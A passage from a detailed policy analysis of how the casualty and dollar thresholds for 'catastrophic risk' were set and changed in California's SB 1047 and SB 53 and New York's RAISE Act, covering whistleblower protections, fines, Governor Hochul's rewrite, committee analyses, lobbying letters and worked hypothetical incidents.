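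If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days. A risk to one person is enough here too. These duties apply to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue.

### Whistleblowers and fines

The harm figure has a bigger effect on whistleblowers. In the February text, an employee only needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a critical risk. The signed law requires reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk from its activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. If an employee thinks a model could help someone kill 40 people and injure few others, that harm is below the figure. California's general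 whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct, but creating such a risk isn't necessarily illegal.

The dollar figure may do little to protect employees, because a model that could steal $2 billion poses a catastrophic risk without obviously endangering public health or safety. But the whistleblower part is broader than the rest of the law in another way. Its own definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures but covers harm from any "foundation model" of a frontier developer, even if the model is not above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

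The harm figure would also have affected fines under the July amendments. A developer could be fined up to $100,000 for a knowing violation, or up to $1 million if the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk. Repeat violations of the more serious kind could bring a $10 million fine. Since a risk of one death was already enough for the higher fine, the catastrophic-risk test would have added little except cases of purely financial harm. The signed law replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity.

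### Who can change the figures

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The requirement does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the harm figures.

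The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards "for the management of catastrophic risk". That phrase only describes evidence for reviewing the three listed definitions, and does not add the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to the review. The department could still comment on those figures, but it could not change them or any other definition, because its report only makes recommendations to the Legislature.

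The July version would have let the Attorney General change the definition of "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not the harm figures.

SB 53 also leaves cities and counties little room to set their own figures. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If "catastrophic risk" has the same meaning there as in the rest of the act, the casualty figure helps determine which local rules are overridden. A city could argue that a rule about risks to 30 people is not about catastrophic risk and so remains valid. On that reading, lowering the figure from 100 to 50 reduced what cities can regulate.

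The Legislature can change either figure with an ordinary bill. Because New York adopted the same definition in 2026, the two states' figures would differ again if only California changed its own.

SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion figure for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million every year. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would buy what about $740 million bought in 2025, so the law will gradually cover smaller financial losses, while the casualty figure stays at 50.

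## The texts of the RAISE Act: one hundred people, then fifty

New York's casualty figure also fell from 100 to 50, but legislators there never voted on the number separately. It was 100 in every version of the bill, including the one Hochul signed in December 2025. In March 2026 the legislature replaced the whole definition with California's, which used 50.

### One hundred people, January to June 2025

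The harm figures were reported before the bill was published. In January 2025 a reporter for MIT Technology Review saw Bores's draft. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of the reporter's article, gives the draft's figures as 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. Bores told the magazine that he had made "a lot of changes" in response to criticism of SB 1047. The article lists several differences between the two bills, such as the lack of a shutdown requirement in Bores's draft, but doesn't include the harm figures among them.

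The date matters because SB 53 had no figures until 27 February. The California text of that day has nearly the same numbers as the New York draft. It also has the unusual phrase "rights in money or property", which appears in the bill Bores introduced six days later. Either one drafter had seen the other's text or both had worked from a common one. Going by the public dates, New York was first, though Wiener's office may have had a private draft by January. So California may well have taken the figure of 100 from New York, a year before New York took the figure of 50 from California.

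Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March. Its definition of critical harm requires 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". On 27 March, Gounardes introduced the companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which has the same definition word for word.

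Both figures applied to both of the bill's harm pathways. The first pathway was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by a model, with little human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill had no separate pathway for cyberattacks, so a cyberattack counted only if it fitted the second pathway. It also had no separate pathway for a model that evades control, and no catch-all for comparable harms.

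Legislators amended the bill twice in June. The figures stayed the same, but the wording around them changed.

| Version | Figures | Developer's acts that count | Human involvement in a model's crimes | Harm done by another person counts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Creation, use, storage or release of a model | "Limited" | The developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" |
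| A print, 3 June | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| B print, 9 June, passed 12 June | Same | Use, storage or release | "No meaningful" | The activities were a substantial factor, and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable |

The change in the last column had the largest effect. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Under the March text, New York's attorney general would have had to show that the model made the attack substantially easier. Under the B print, the attorney general would also have had to show that the developer could reasonably have foreseen such an attack and prevented it with a better design or better safeguards.

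Dropping the word "creation" probably mattered less, because storage still counted, and a developer whose unreleased model was stolen would have stored it.

The June amendments also changed the fines and reduced developers' duties. The March text capped fines at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for repeat violations. The A print, as published by the New York State Senate, replaced these with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing power. The B print then removed the yearly outside audits and the protections for employees who report risks.

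Both chambers passed the B print on 12 June. SB 53's figure was still "more than 100" that day, so the two states' casualty figures differed by one person. California lowered its figure to 50 five weeks later, after New York's legislature had finished with its text. The RAISE Act went to the governor almost six months after it passed. New York had the higher figure in December because of timing, and nothing suggests that its legislators had compared the two numbers and preferred 100.

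### Hochul's rewrite

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on Tuesday 9 December, according to Open States' *S 6953*. A New York governor has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, so she had until 20 December. She sent back a marked-up copy the day she received it. People who had seen the copy told Axios that it crossed out the original text and replaced it with language nearly identical to SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

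The newsletter Transformer had broken the story. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* lists the differences that mattered to two sources who had read the proposal. The proposal covered companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on computing power, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, and capped fines at $1 million. It required developers to report incidents only after harm had occurred. It also left out a provision on small models that companies train on the output of larger ones (distillation). The sources did not mention the casualty figure.

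Hochul may have wanted California's text for several reasons. AI companies had been urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, and some people were proposing SB 53 as a model for a national standard. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the committee had scared the governor. Her spokesperson replied that donations don't affect her decisions.

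Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that the governor's proposal did not follow those preferences either. This suggests that matching California was an aim in itself. If so, the figure of 50 would have come with the rest of SB 53's text unless someone objected.

The sponsors did object to other parts, and they won some of them back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the result. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must do so once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas the California text requires only that they describe their approach. A new state office oversees the law. The maximum fine for repeat violations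 is $3 million, up from $1 million in Hochul's proposal. None of these gains changed the definition of a catastrophe.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December with an approval memorandum, listed as number 76 in BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) quotes a passage in which she calls the agreed changes "certain clarifications" and gives published safety frameworks and 72-hour reports as examples. That phrase understates the agreement, which was to repeal everything she was signing. Her public statement was plainer about the aim, saying that the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) also praised the alignment, as a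 step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

### How fifty entered the law

Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 as A9449, and Gounardes introduced its Senate companion, S8828, two days later. The Senate passed S8828 by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

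The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (A9449, 2026) repeals the June article and replaces "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk". The new definition uses California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and its single-incident limit, pathways and exclusions.

Some of the copied wording fits New York poorly. The bill's findings, like SB 53's, give wildfire forecasting as one of AI's main benefits, which is a more natural choice for California. The June text had referred to crimes "specified in the penal law", New York's criminal code. The amendment instead uses Californian legal terms, listing murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". New York prosecutes most theft as larceny and treats extortion as one way of committing it. The drafters probably did not reconsider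 the number of casualties, since they did not even change the names of the crimes.

The public accounts of the deal don't mention the change from 100 to 50, though some omissions mean more than others. Lapowsky's sources were complaining that Hochul had weakened the bill, so they had little reason to bring up a lower figure, which makes the law stricter. The sponsors' announcement compares the new law with California's, whose figure is also 50. Morrison Foerster list three changes that the amendment made and leave out the casualty figure, but they also omit the removal of the ban on dangerous releases, so the list is clearly incomplete. Pozza and colleagues quote the new definition without noting that the figure used to be 100.

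The sponsors' silence is still a little surprising, because they wanted to show that they had gained something from the negotiations and could have pointed out that the law would now cover attacks half as large. The most likely explanation is that nobody bargained over the number. It was almost certainly already in the copy that Hochul sent back on 9 December, and it stayed there. Someone may have raised it in private or during a floor debate, but the number would still have come from California.

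### A lower figure and lighter duties

On its own, the change from 100 to 50 would have made the RAISE Act stricter. But it came with other changes that mostly made the law weaker.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty figure | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Dollar figure | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value |
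| Harm from several incidents | No limit on adding it together | Only a single incident counts |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal, if the developer publishes the required reports |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Models made by distillation | Count as frontier models above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule |
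| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model could help someone make a weapon that would kill 60 people and injure few others. The June text would not have banned the model's release, because deaths and injuries would total fewer than 100. Under the amended law, the developer may release the model after including a summary of the risk in a public report. If the weapon could kill 500 people, the June text would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable, but the amended law would still allow it on the same condition as before.

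So the lower figure increased the number of risks that developers must write about, while the rest of the deal removed the main consequence of a risk reaching that figure. One partial exception is that the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that could kill 60 people, the company must comply, but it decides what the framework rules out. It can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

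The deal moved the RAISE Act further in a direction state bills were already taking. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped it with SB 53 among the bills that had shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047. At that point the RAISE Act still banned dangerous releases, which made it less typical than SB 53.

A few changes broadened the law. Under the June text, a frontier model had to have cost more than $100 million in computing power. The amended text requires only that its training took more than 10^26 operations. When another person does the harm, the attorney general no longer has to show that the developer could have foreseen and prevented it. The amended text also lists a model evading control as a separate way the harm can occur.

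New York's figures may also be easier to revisit than California's. From 2028, the new state office must publish a yearly report with any "recommended updates to this article", and the article includes the harm figures. California's yearly review doesn't cover its harm figures. In both states, though, only the legislature could change the figures.

### "More than" and "at least"

The June text used "one hundred or more" and "at least", which include the number itself. New York now uses California's wording, "more than", which excludes it. Exactly 100 casualties would therefore have met New York's old casualty figure, while the new one requires at least 51.

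The difference between at least $1 billion and more than $1 billion is one cent. Estimates of the damage from a large cyberattack can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, so the wording would matter only if both sides accepted a figure of exactly $1 billion. Summaries often get the wording wrong. For example, BillTrack50's AI-generated summary gives the June figure as "over $1 billion".

### Six invented incidents

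The table applies four definitions to the same incidents: SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it, SB 53 as signed, and the RAISE Act before and after the amendment. It assumes that each incident fits one of the harm pathways in the law being applied and that the model contributed enough to count. The incidents with financial losses are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out on its own, and they hurt nobody.

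| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries | Probably counts | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| A cyberattack costing $700 million | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Exactly 50 people killed or seriously injured | Probably counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
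| Exactly $1 billion lost | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Two linked attacks costing $600 million each | Counts | Probably does not count | Probably counts | Probably does not count |
| A $3 billion fall in share value and no other loss | Unclear | Does not count | Unclear | Does not count |

The SB 53 column and the last column match because their definitions are the same. The two RAISE columns show that New York's change widened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. The law now covers the attack with 55 casualties, but it no longer covers the loss of exactly $1 billion and probably no longer covers the two linked attacks. The change also settled the question of share prices in developers' favor.

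The first incident's total of 55 is only five above the figure, so the result could depend on whether a few of the injuries are "serious". The two states' laws now use the same words, but neither defines that term, so courts in the two states could count the same victims differently. If five of the 25 injured people had simple broken arms, a court that borrowed the California Penal Code's definition, which includes broken bones, would count them and reach 55. New York's penal law reserves "serious physical injury" for injuries that create a substantial risk of death or do grave or lasting harm, so a court that used that definition would probably leave the five out and reach exactly 50, which is not enough. But a court could instead borrow the definition in New York's car insurance law, which counts any fracture as a "serious injury".

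SB 1047 would probably cover both incidents with casualties, but neither is certain because the bill never defined "mass casualties". The case is stronger for the incident with 30 deaths than for the one in which 50 people were injured and all survived.

The two linked attacks each count under SB 1047 because each causes more than $500 million in damage. Under the June RAISE text, their damage has to be added together to reach $1 billion. That definition didn't limit the harm to one incident, and "conduct" is broad enough to cover two attacks by the same model. A developer could have argued that each attack was a separate crime and needed its own billion dollars of damage, but that reads a limit into the text. The amended law does limit the harm to one incident, so the attacks would count only if a court treated them as one.

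It is unclear whether the fall in share value counts under the June text, which refers to "damages to rights in money or property". Shareholders still own the same shares after the price drops, so their rights are arguably intact. But in law "damages" usually means money that compensates for a loss, and on that reading the $3 billion might count. SB 1047 leaves the same doubt because it refers only to "damage" in its cyberattack provision. The amended RAISE Act copies California's exclusion for share value.

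None of these laws lets a large financial loss make up for a casualty count that falls slightly short. Suppose a model attacks a chemical plant on its own, seriously injuring 45 people and causing $900 million of damage. SB 1047 would have covered the attack because of the financial damage alone. The attack falls short of both figures in SB 53 and in both versions of the RAISE Act, although most people would think it worse than one that cost $1.1 billion and hurt nobody.

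## What committee analyses, sponsors and opponents said about the figures

California's legislative staff explained many of the numbers in SB 1047 and SB 53, but six of their analyses contain no reason for any of the harm figures. The six are by:

- the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), on SB 1047, for its hearing of 2 April 2024;
- the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), on SB 1047, for 18 June 2024;
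- the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), on SB 53, for 16 July 2025;
- the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), on SB 53 again, for 11 September 2025;
- the Assembly's floor staff, on the 2 September version of SB 53;
- the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), on the 5 September version.

Staff also wrote other analyses, such as those for the Senate Governmental Organization Committee and the appropriations committees, which may contain a reason. But three of the six come from the Assembly privacy committee, which rewrote SB 1047's definition in 2024 and printed the cut from 100 people to 50 in 2025. If staff had written down a reason, it would most likely be in those three.

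The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff chose in June 2024 not to repeat what the Senate Judiciary Committee had covered, and the Assembly's floor staff referred readers to the policy committee for a full analysis of SB 53. The earlier analyses, from April 2024 and July 2025, don't explain the figures either.

This matters because staff often did explain numbers. The table lists some explanations that staff and Wiener gave in the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of April 2024 and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of July 2025.

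| Number | Bill | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 1047, later SB 53 | About ten times the computing power behind the largest models of early 2024, and the same line as in President Biden's executive order on AI |
| More than $100 million in yearly revenue | SB 53, July 2025 | The AI company Anthropic had just mentioned this threshold in its own proposal, and it would spare small startups |
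| Outside audits from 2030 | SB 53, July 2025 | The auditing industry would have four years to grow |
| 24 hours to report an imminent danger | SB 53, July 2025 | Law enforcement can respond faster than the attorney general |
| Mass casualties or $500 million | SB 1047 | None |
| 100 people, then 50, or $1 billion | SB 53 | None |

Readers can judge whether the number makes sense by looking up the executive order or Anthropic's proposal, but no one can check the harm figures this way.

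### High enough to be rare

Committee staff commented on how large the figures were. In April 2024, Senate Judiciary Committee staff told members that the "level of potential carnage" needed for a hazardous capability under SB 1047 was "substantial". In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill against what they called misconceptions. They pointed out that it would stop a release only where there were unreasonable risks of mass casualties or "massive economic damages". In July 2025, the same committee's staff wrote that SB 53's "high threshold" meant that "only the most dire situations are captured".

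In each case, the staff were reassuring members that the bill would not cover ordinary software or ordinary accidents. That is a reason to choose a high figure, but it doesn't help in choosing between 50 people and 100, or $500 million and $1 billion. If the aim was to cover only the most dire situations, 1,000 people would have been a better figure.

The July comment is also hard to reconcile with the rest of that analysis. The staff praised the threshold as high when it was 100 people, but 13 pages later they printed an amendment that lowered it to 50. They may have thought 50 was still high, or they may have meant the whole definition, since the comment comes right after the requirement that the harm involve a dangerous capability. They did not explain why a threshold they had praised needed to change.

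### The argument from risks that AI adds

The July and September 2025 analyses of SB 53 come closest to deriving the figures. Both quote the advice of the governor's expert group to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people already faced from earlier technology such as search engines. The staff then introduce the bill's definition with the words "To that end", as if the entire definition, including the figures, followed from that advice.

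Committee staff argue that each of the listed capabilities used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to a page about deadly pathogens, for example, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new pathogen. This argument supports the weapons pathway, which requires "expert-level" help, and the exclusion for information that people can easily find elsewhere. It applies less well to theft and extortion, which have never required much expertise.

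The argument doesn't lead to a particular figure, though, because the size of a harm is separate from how much AI adds to its risk. If terrorists have a 1 percent chance each year of carrying out a certain chemical attack, and a model's help raises it to 3 percent, the model adds two percentage points whether the attack would kill 20 people or 2,000. If another attack would kill 500 people, ten times SB 53's casualty figure, but is no easier with a model than with a search engine, the model adds no marginal risk.

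The advice refers to "previous levels of risks that society is accustomed to", so a drafter could count past disasters of each kind and set the figure just above their usual size. This would probably give a different figure for each pathway, because chemical attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people are rare outside war, while the NotPetya malware alone did roughly ten times SB 53's dollar figure in damage. The staff counted no past incidents, and the bill applies the same two figures to every pathway.

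The argument cannot be the origin of the first figures, because SB 53 already used 100 people and $1 billion on 27 February 2025. Public comment on the expert group's draft did not begin until March, and the final report came out in June. The advice could in principle have influenced the later cut from 100 people to 50, but the staff never connect the two.

Opponents used the same advice against the definition. In a letter quoted in the July analysis, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) urged Wiener to "better align" the bill with the marginal-risk standard. The coalition objected that people already use the internet and ordinary computers for ransomware attacks that can cause deaths and large losses, so a definition based on the amount of harm would include risks that have little to do with advanced AI. It was right that a harm figure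 can't separate those risks from the risks of advanced AI. SB 53 relies on its pathways and exclusions to do that, and the coalition mostly wanted those narrowed.

### How staff handled the change to 50

The September analysis opens with a long list of changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The list omits the cut from 100 people to 50 because it covers only changes made after the committee's vote in July, and the cut was part of the amendments the committee adopted at that hearing. The cut also widened the definition, so it would not have belonged on a list of changes that narrowed the bill.

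The omission in the July analysis is harder to explain. The staff spend about five pages giving reasons for the changes to reporting, audits, fines and the revenue threshold, but the new casualty figure appears only in the marked-up text that follows. They may have considered the cut minor, but halving or doubling a figure is a substantive change. Members who read only the explanation would not have known about the cut.

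Both analyses also compare SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, but without mentioning the figure. The staff wrote in July that the two bills "similarly define the types of risks" they address, although the amendments in the same document made California's casualty figure half of New York's. In September the staff kept that sentence but updated the comparison of deadlines and fines around it.

The committee staff do not seem to have followed the New York text closely. In July they called yearly audits arguably the most significant difference between the bills, although New York had dropped its audit requirement a month earlier. Their footnote links to the A print, the version before that change. This makes it less likely that California lowered its figure in response to New York's, at least on the staff's initiative.

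In September the staff revised only parts of their July passage on catastrophic risk. They changed 100 to 50, removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and rewrote the list of pathways, but left in "damage to rights in money or property", which the July amendments had replaced. The sentence about a "high threshold" also disappeared. It had stood between two passages that the staff had to rewrite and may have been removed along with them, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean they no longer thought the threshold was high.

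Successive analyses repeated the mistake of describing the casualty figure as a number of deaths. The Assembly's floor staff copied it, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators before their final vote that a catastrophic risk meant an event "causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A senator who relied on this description would have thought an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway fell well short of the figure, when it would probably have exceeded it.

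### Dixon's question about the worst scenario

The Assembly committee heard SB 53 a second time on 11 September because the bill had changed substantially since July. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a member came close to asking about the size of the harms only once, when vice chair Diane Dixon asked Wiener what the "worst scenario" was and whether he was talking about something that could "destroy the human race".

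Wiener answered with kinds of harm, mentioning models that could produce weapons of mass destruction or help someone disable the banks or the power supply, and cybercrimes that "affect a huge number of people and create huge damages". He said these concerns had come from the AI labs themselves. Dixon called them great examples and moved on to whether criminals would obey the law.

He did cite the computing threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold and the maximum fine of $1 million in his opening statement. His answer was not really an evasion, because Dixon had asked for the worst case and the harm figure marks the least severe case that counts as catastrophic. But nobody at the hearing, held the day before the Assembly voted on the bill, mentioned 50 people or $1 billion.

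Some of Wiener's examples also fit the definition badly. By then SB 53 covered a cyberattack only if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that made it "easier" for people to shut down the grid would probably not have counted. He also mentioned chatbots that had tried to get children to kill themselves, which he called "catastrophic for that family", and said that this "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions. It almost certainly doesn't, because one death is far below the figure and a court would be unlikely to treat suicides in separate homes as a single incident. He was evidently describing the bill's general purpose without checking each example against the definition.

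At the hearing, Wiener said that SB 53 first went through the committee with "jointly agreed upon amendments", and that his office then worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, on later changes. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that supported the bill, likewise described the final round as the result of negotiations with the administration and others. The figure of 50 was part of the July amendments, so if Wiener's account is complete, it came out of discussions between his office and the committee, possibly with the groups behind the bill, before the main talks with the governor's side began. His account does not rule out earlier informal contacts.

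The opponents who spoke didn't raise the figures either. CalChamber's representative referred members to its letter, and three other trade groups said they agreed. The chair had allowed each side only two witnesses, with two minutes each, so we can infer little from the omission.

### The case for dropping the $500 million

In the letters that staff quoted, one organisation asked for a change to a harm figure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported SB 1047 but called its $500 million figure "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it from the pathways for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the letter in April 2024.

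The institute argued that a developer ought to examine any model that could help with attacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not the damage would "verifiably exceed" a set sum. It also argued that early testing could hardly show whether the damage would exceed that sum. This second argument applies to any harm figure. A tester can find out whether a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water pump. But the cost of an attack depends on how many utilities use that software, how quickly they notice the attack and whether their backups work, so the same flaw might lead to $5 million or $5 billion of damage.

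But removing the figure would have changed the bill a great deal. The bill at that time prohibited releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Without a minimum amount of damage, the prohibition could have covered a model that helped a hacker disable one small utility for an afternoon. The staff could no longer have described the harms as substantial, and opponents would have had much better grounds for calling the bill too broad. A lower figure might have answered the first argument with fewer of these problems, but the institute didn't propose one.

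The staff printed the recommendation without responding to it. Their next paragraph gives Wiener's general view that the largest models need reasonable guardrails because nobody knows what they will be able to do. The $500 million figure remained in the final version of the bill.

The institute also pointed out that the bill counted property damage for two pathways but only casualties for weapons, and it asked Wiener to count property damage for weapons too. In June the Assembly committee instead added mass casualties to the two pathways that had counted only property damage. The institute's letter may have prompted this, although the committee staff didn't mention it. SB 53 later counted property damage from weapons, as the institute had asked, but its dollar figure was twice the one the institute had wanted to remove.

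SB 53 leaves the testing problem to the companies. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the developer decides which test results correspond to 50 casualties or $1 billion. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that outside experts could run the same tests and check a company's reports. That would catch misreported results, but two companies could still set very different thresholds for the same harm figure.

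### What the other supporters defended

In California, a bill's "sponsors" include outside groups that help develop and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The last two also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project. In the letters that staff quoted, these groups wrote much more about which companies the bills would cover than about which disasters they would cover.

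Encode wrote in its letter on SB 1047 that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million and that no such model was publicly known to exist yet. The Center for AI Safety quoted the 2023 statement by hundreds of experts that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Extinction is a reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't help in choosing a harm figure, because almost any figure is tiny by comparison, and fifty people, for example, are about one in 160 million of the world's population.

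A law could set a low figure because smaller disasters give warning of larger ones, or because a model that can help kill 60 people may be able to help kill far more. Either would have been a good argument for lowering the figure to 50. The sponsors made neither argument in the passages that staff quoted, though they may have done so elsewhere.

The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote the most systematic defence of SB 53, in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes at length. They matched four recommendations from the governor's expert group, on safety plans, testing, incident reports and whistleblowers, with parts of the bill. They also defended the computing threshold and the power to update it. None of these points concerns the harm figures. The letter refers only to "the most severe risks" and names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are kinds of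 harm rather than amounts.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, would have to apply the figures to its own models. Its letter, quoted in the September analysis, described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". This is SB 1047's vague language, which SB 53 had replaced with a number. The shorthand is harmless in a letter of support, but it suggests that the exact figures were not why the company backed the bill.

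In these analyses, Wiener explained at length why SB 1047 applied above 10^26 operations and described SB 53's reportable incidents as "carefully defined", but he gave no reason for the size of the harms. If the figure of 100 came from New York, Bores may be part of the explanation, since he presented his draft as a response to criticism of SB 1047. The complaint that "mass casualties" was vague could explain the use of a fixed number, but not the choice of 100.

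### Objections to the definitions

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed both bills. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it complained that SB 1047 would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". The committee's staff replied that leading AI researchers and executives took these dangers seriously. They could have added that the bill covered only harms involving mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparable severity, which excludes most conceivable harms.

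A year later the association objected in a letter that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk "lacks clear and objective thresholds". Taken literally this is wrong, since the definition had two numerical thresholds. As quoted in the July analysis, the letter also has "materially likely" in quotation marks, as if the phrase came from the definition, which doesn't contain it. The association also criticized a $100 million limit on computing costs that the July version did not have.

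A better objection is that SB 53 puts a number on the size of a risk but not on its probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability for meeting that test. Suppose a developer believes that its model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 200 people. The attack is large enough, but one lawyer could call the risk material and another negligible. Changing the casualty figure from 100 to 50 doesn't resolve that disagreement.

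The CalChamber coalition made a related point about the bill's protections for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. In a letter quoted in the September analysis, the coalition called these terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a "brightline threshold". The harm figure sets a clear threshold for the size of the harm, but the employee still has to judge whether the danger is specific and substantial. The staff quoted the objection without answering it. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, praised the whistleblower protections without discussing how an employee would apply the test.

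The coalition's July letter was the most detailed criticism of the definition. Under the heading of overbreadth, the coalition quoted the figures of 100 people and $1 billion but objected to the words that followed. It said the bill was "vastly expanding" its scope by also counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The table compares the coalition's requests and complaints, as quoted in the July analysis, with the bill the committee considered in September.

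| What the coalition wanted changed in July | SB 53 in September |
|---|---|
| Harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" counts | Only harm from a single incident counts |
| Publicly available information is not excluded | Excluded |
| Federal operations are not excluded | Lawful federal activity excluded |
| Contributions that are not material are not excluded | Excluded where a model is combined with other software |
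| A model that can "assist in a cyberattack" is covered | Only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight are covered |
| "Dangerous capability" overlaps with "catastrophic risk" | Merged into one definition |
| Blackmail and theft by deception are covered | Extortion and theft by false pretense are still covered |

The text matches the letter closely enough that the letter very probably influenced it, although other opponents and the governor's administration were also pressing for changes. The staff attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns.

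The coalition got most of what it wanted on the definition, while the casualty figure became less favorable to it. Its July letter, dated four days before the hearing, was about the version with 100 people. By September the figure was 50, and the quoted part of the coalition's new letter contains no objection to it. The staff cut some passages from that letter, so they may have left out a complaint, but it can't have been one of the coalition's main points, since its other objections appear under separate headings.

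This makes sense because the cut affected so few cases. It mattered only for an incident with between 51 and 100 people killed or seriously injured and no more than $1 billion in damage. A developer assessing a model before release can rarely predict casualties that precisely. If it thinks an attack could hurt anywhere from 20 to 2,000 people, it will probably treat the risk as catastrophic under either figure. By contrast, removing a few words about assistance with cyberattacks took a whole class of attacks out of the definition, whatever their size. An industry lobbyist with limited time therefore had good reason to focus on the wording rather than the number.

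## The 2024 veto message and the expert report that followed

Newsom didn't discuss the numbers either. His veto message of 29 September 2024 doesn't contain "mass casualties", $500 million, or the bill's term "critical harm". He refers twice to "catastrophic harm" and once to "a major catastrophe", without indicating how large a harm would have to be to qualify. This counts against the most obvious explanation of SB 53's higher dollar figure, which is that Wiener doubled SB 1047's $500 million to answer the veto.

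### What Newsom objected to

The message starts with how SB 1047 chose which models to cover. Newsom presented the debate as whether to regulate models by their cost and number of computations or to judge "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The word "threshold" appears only in this passage, where it means the level above which a law covers a model.

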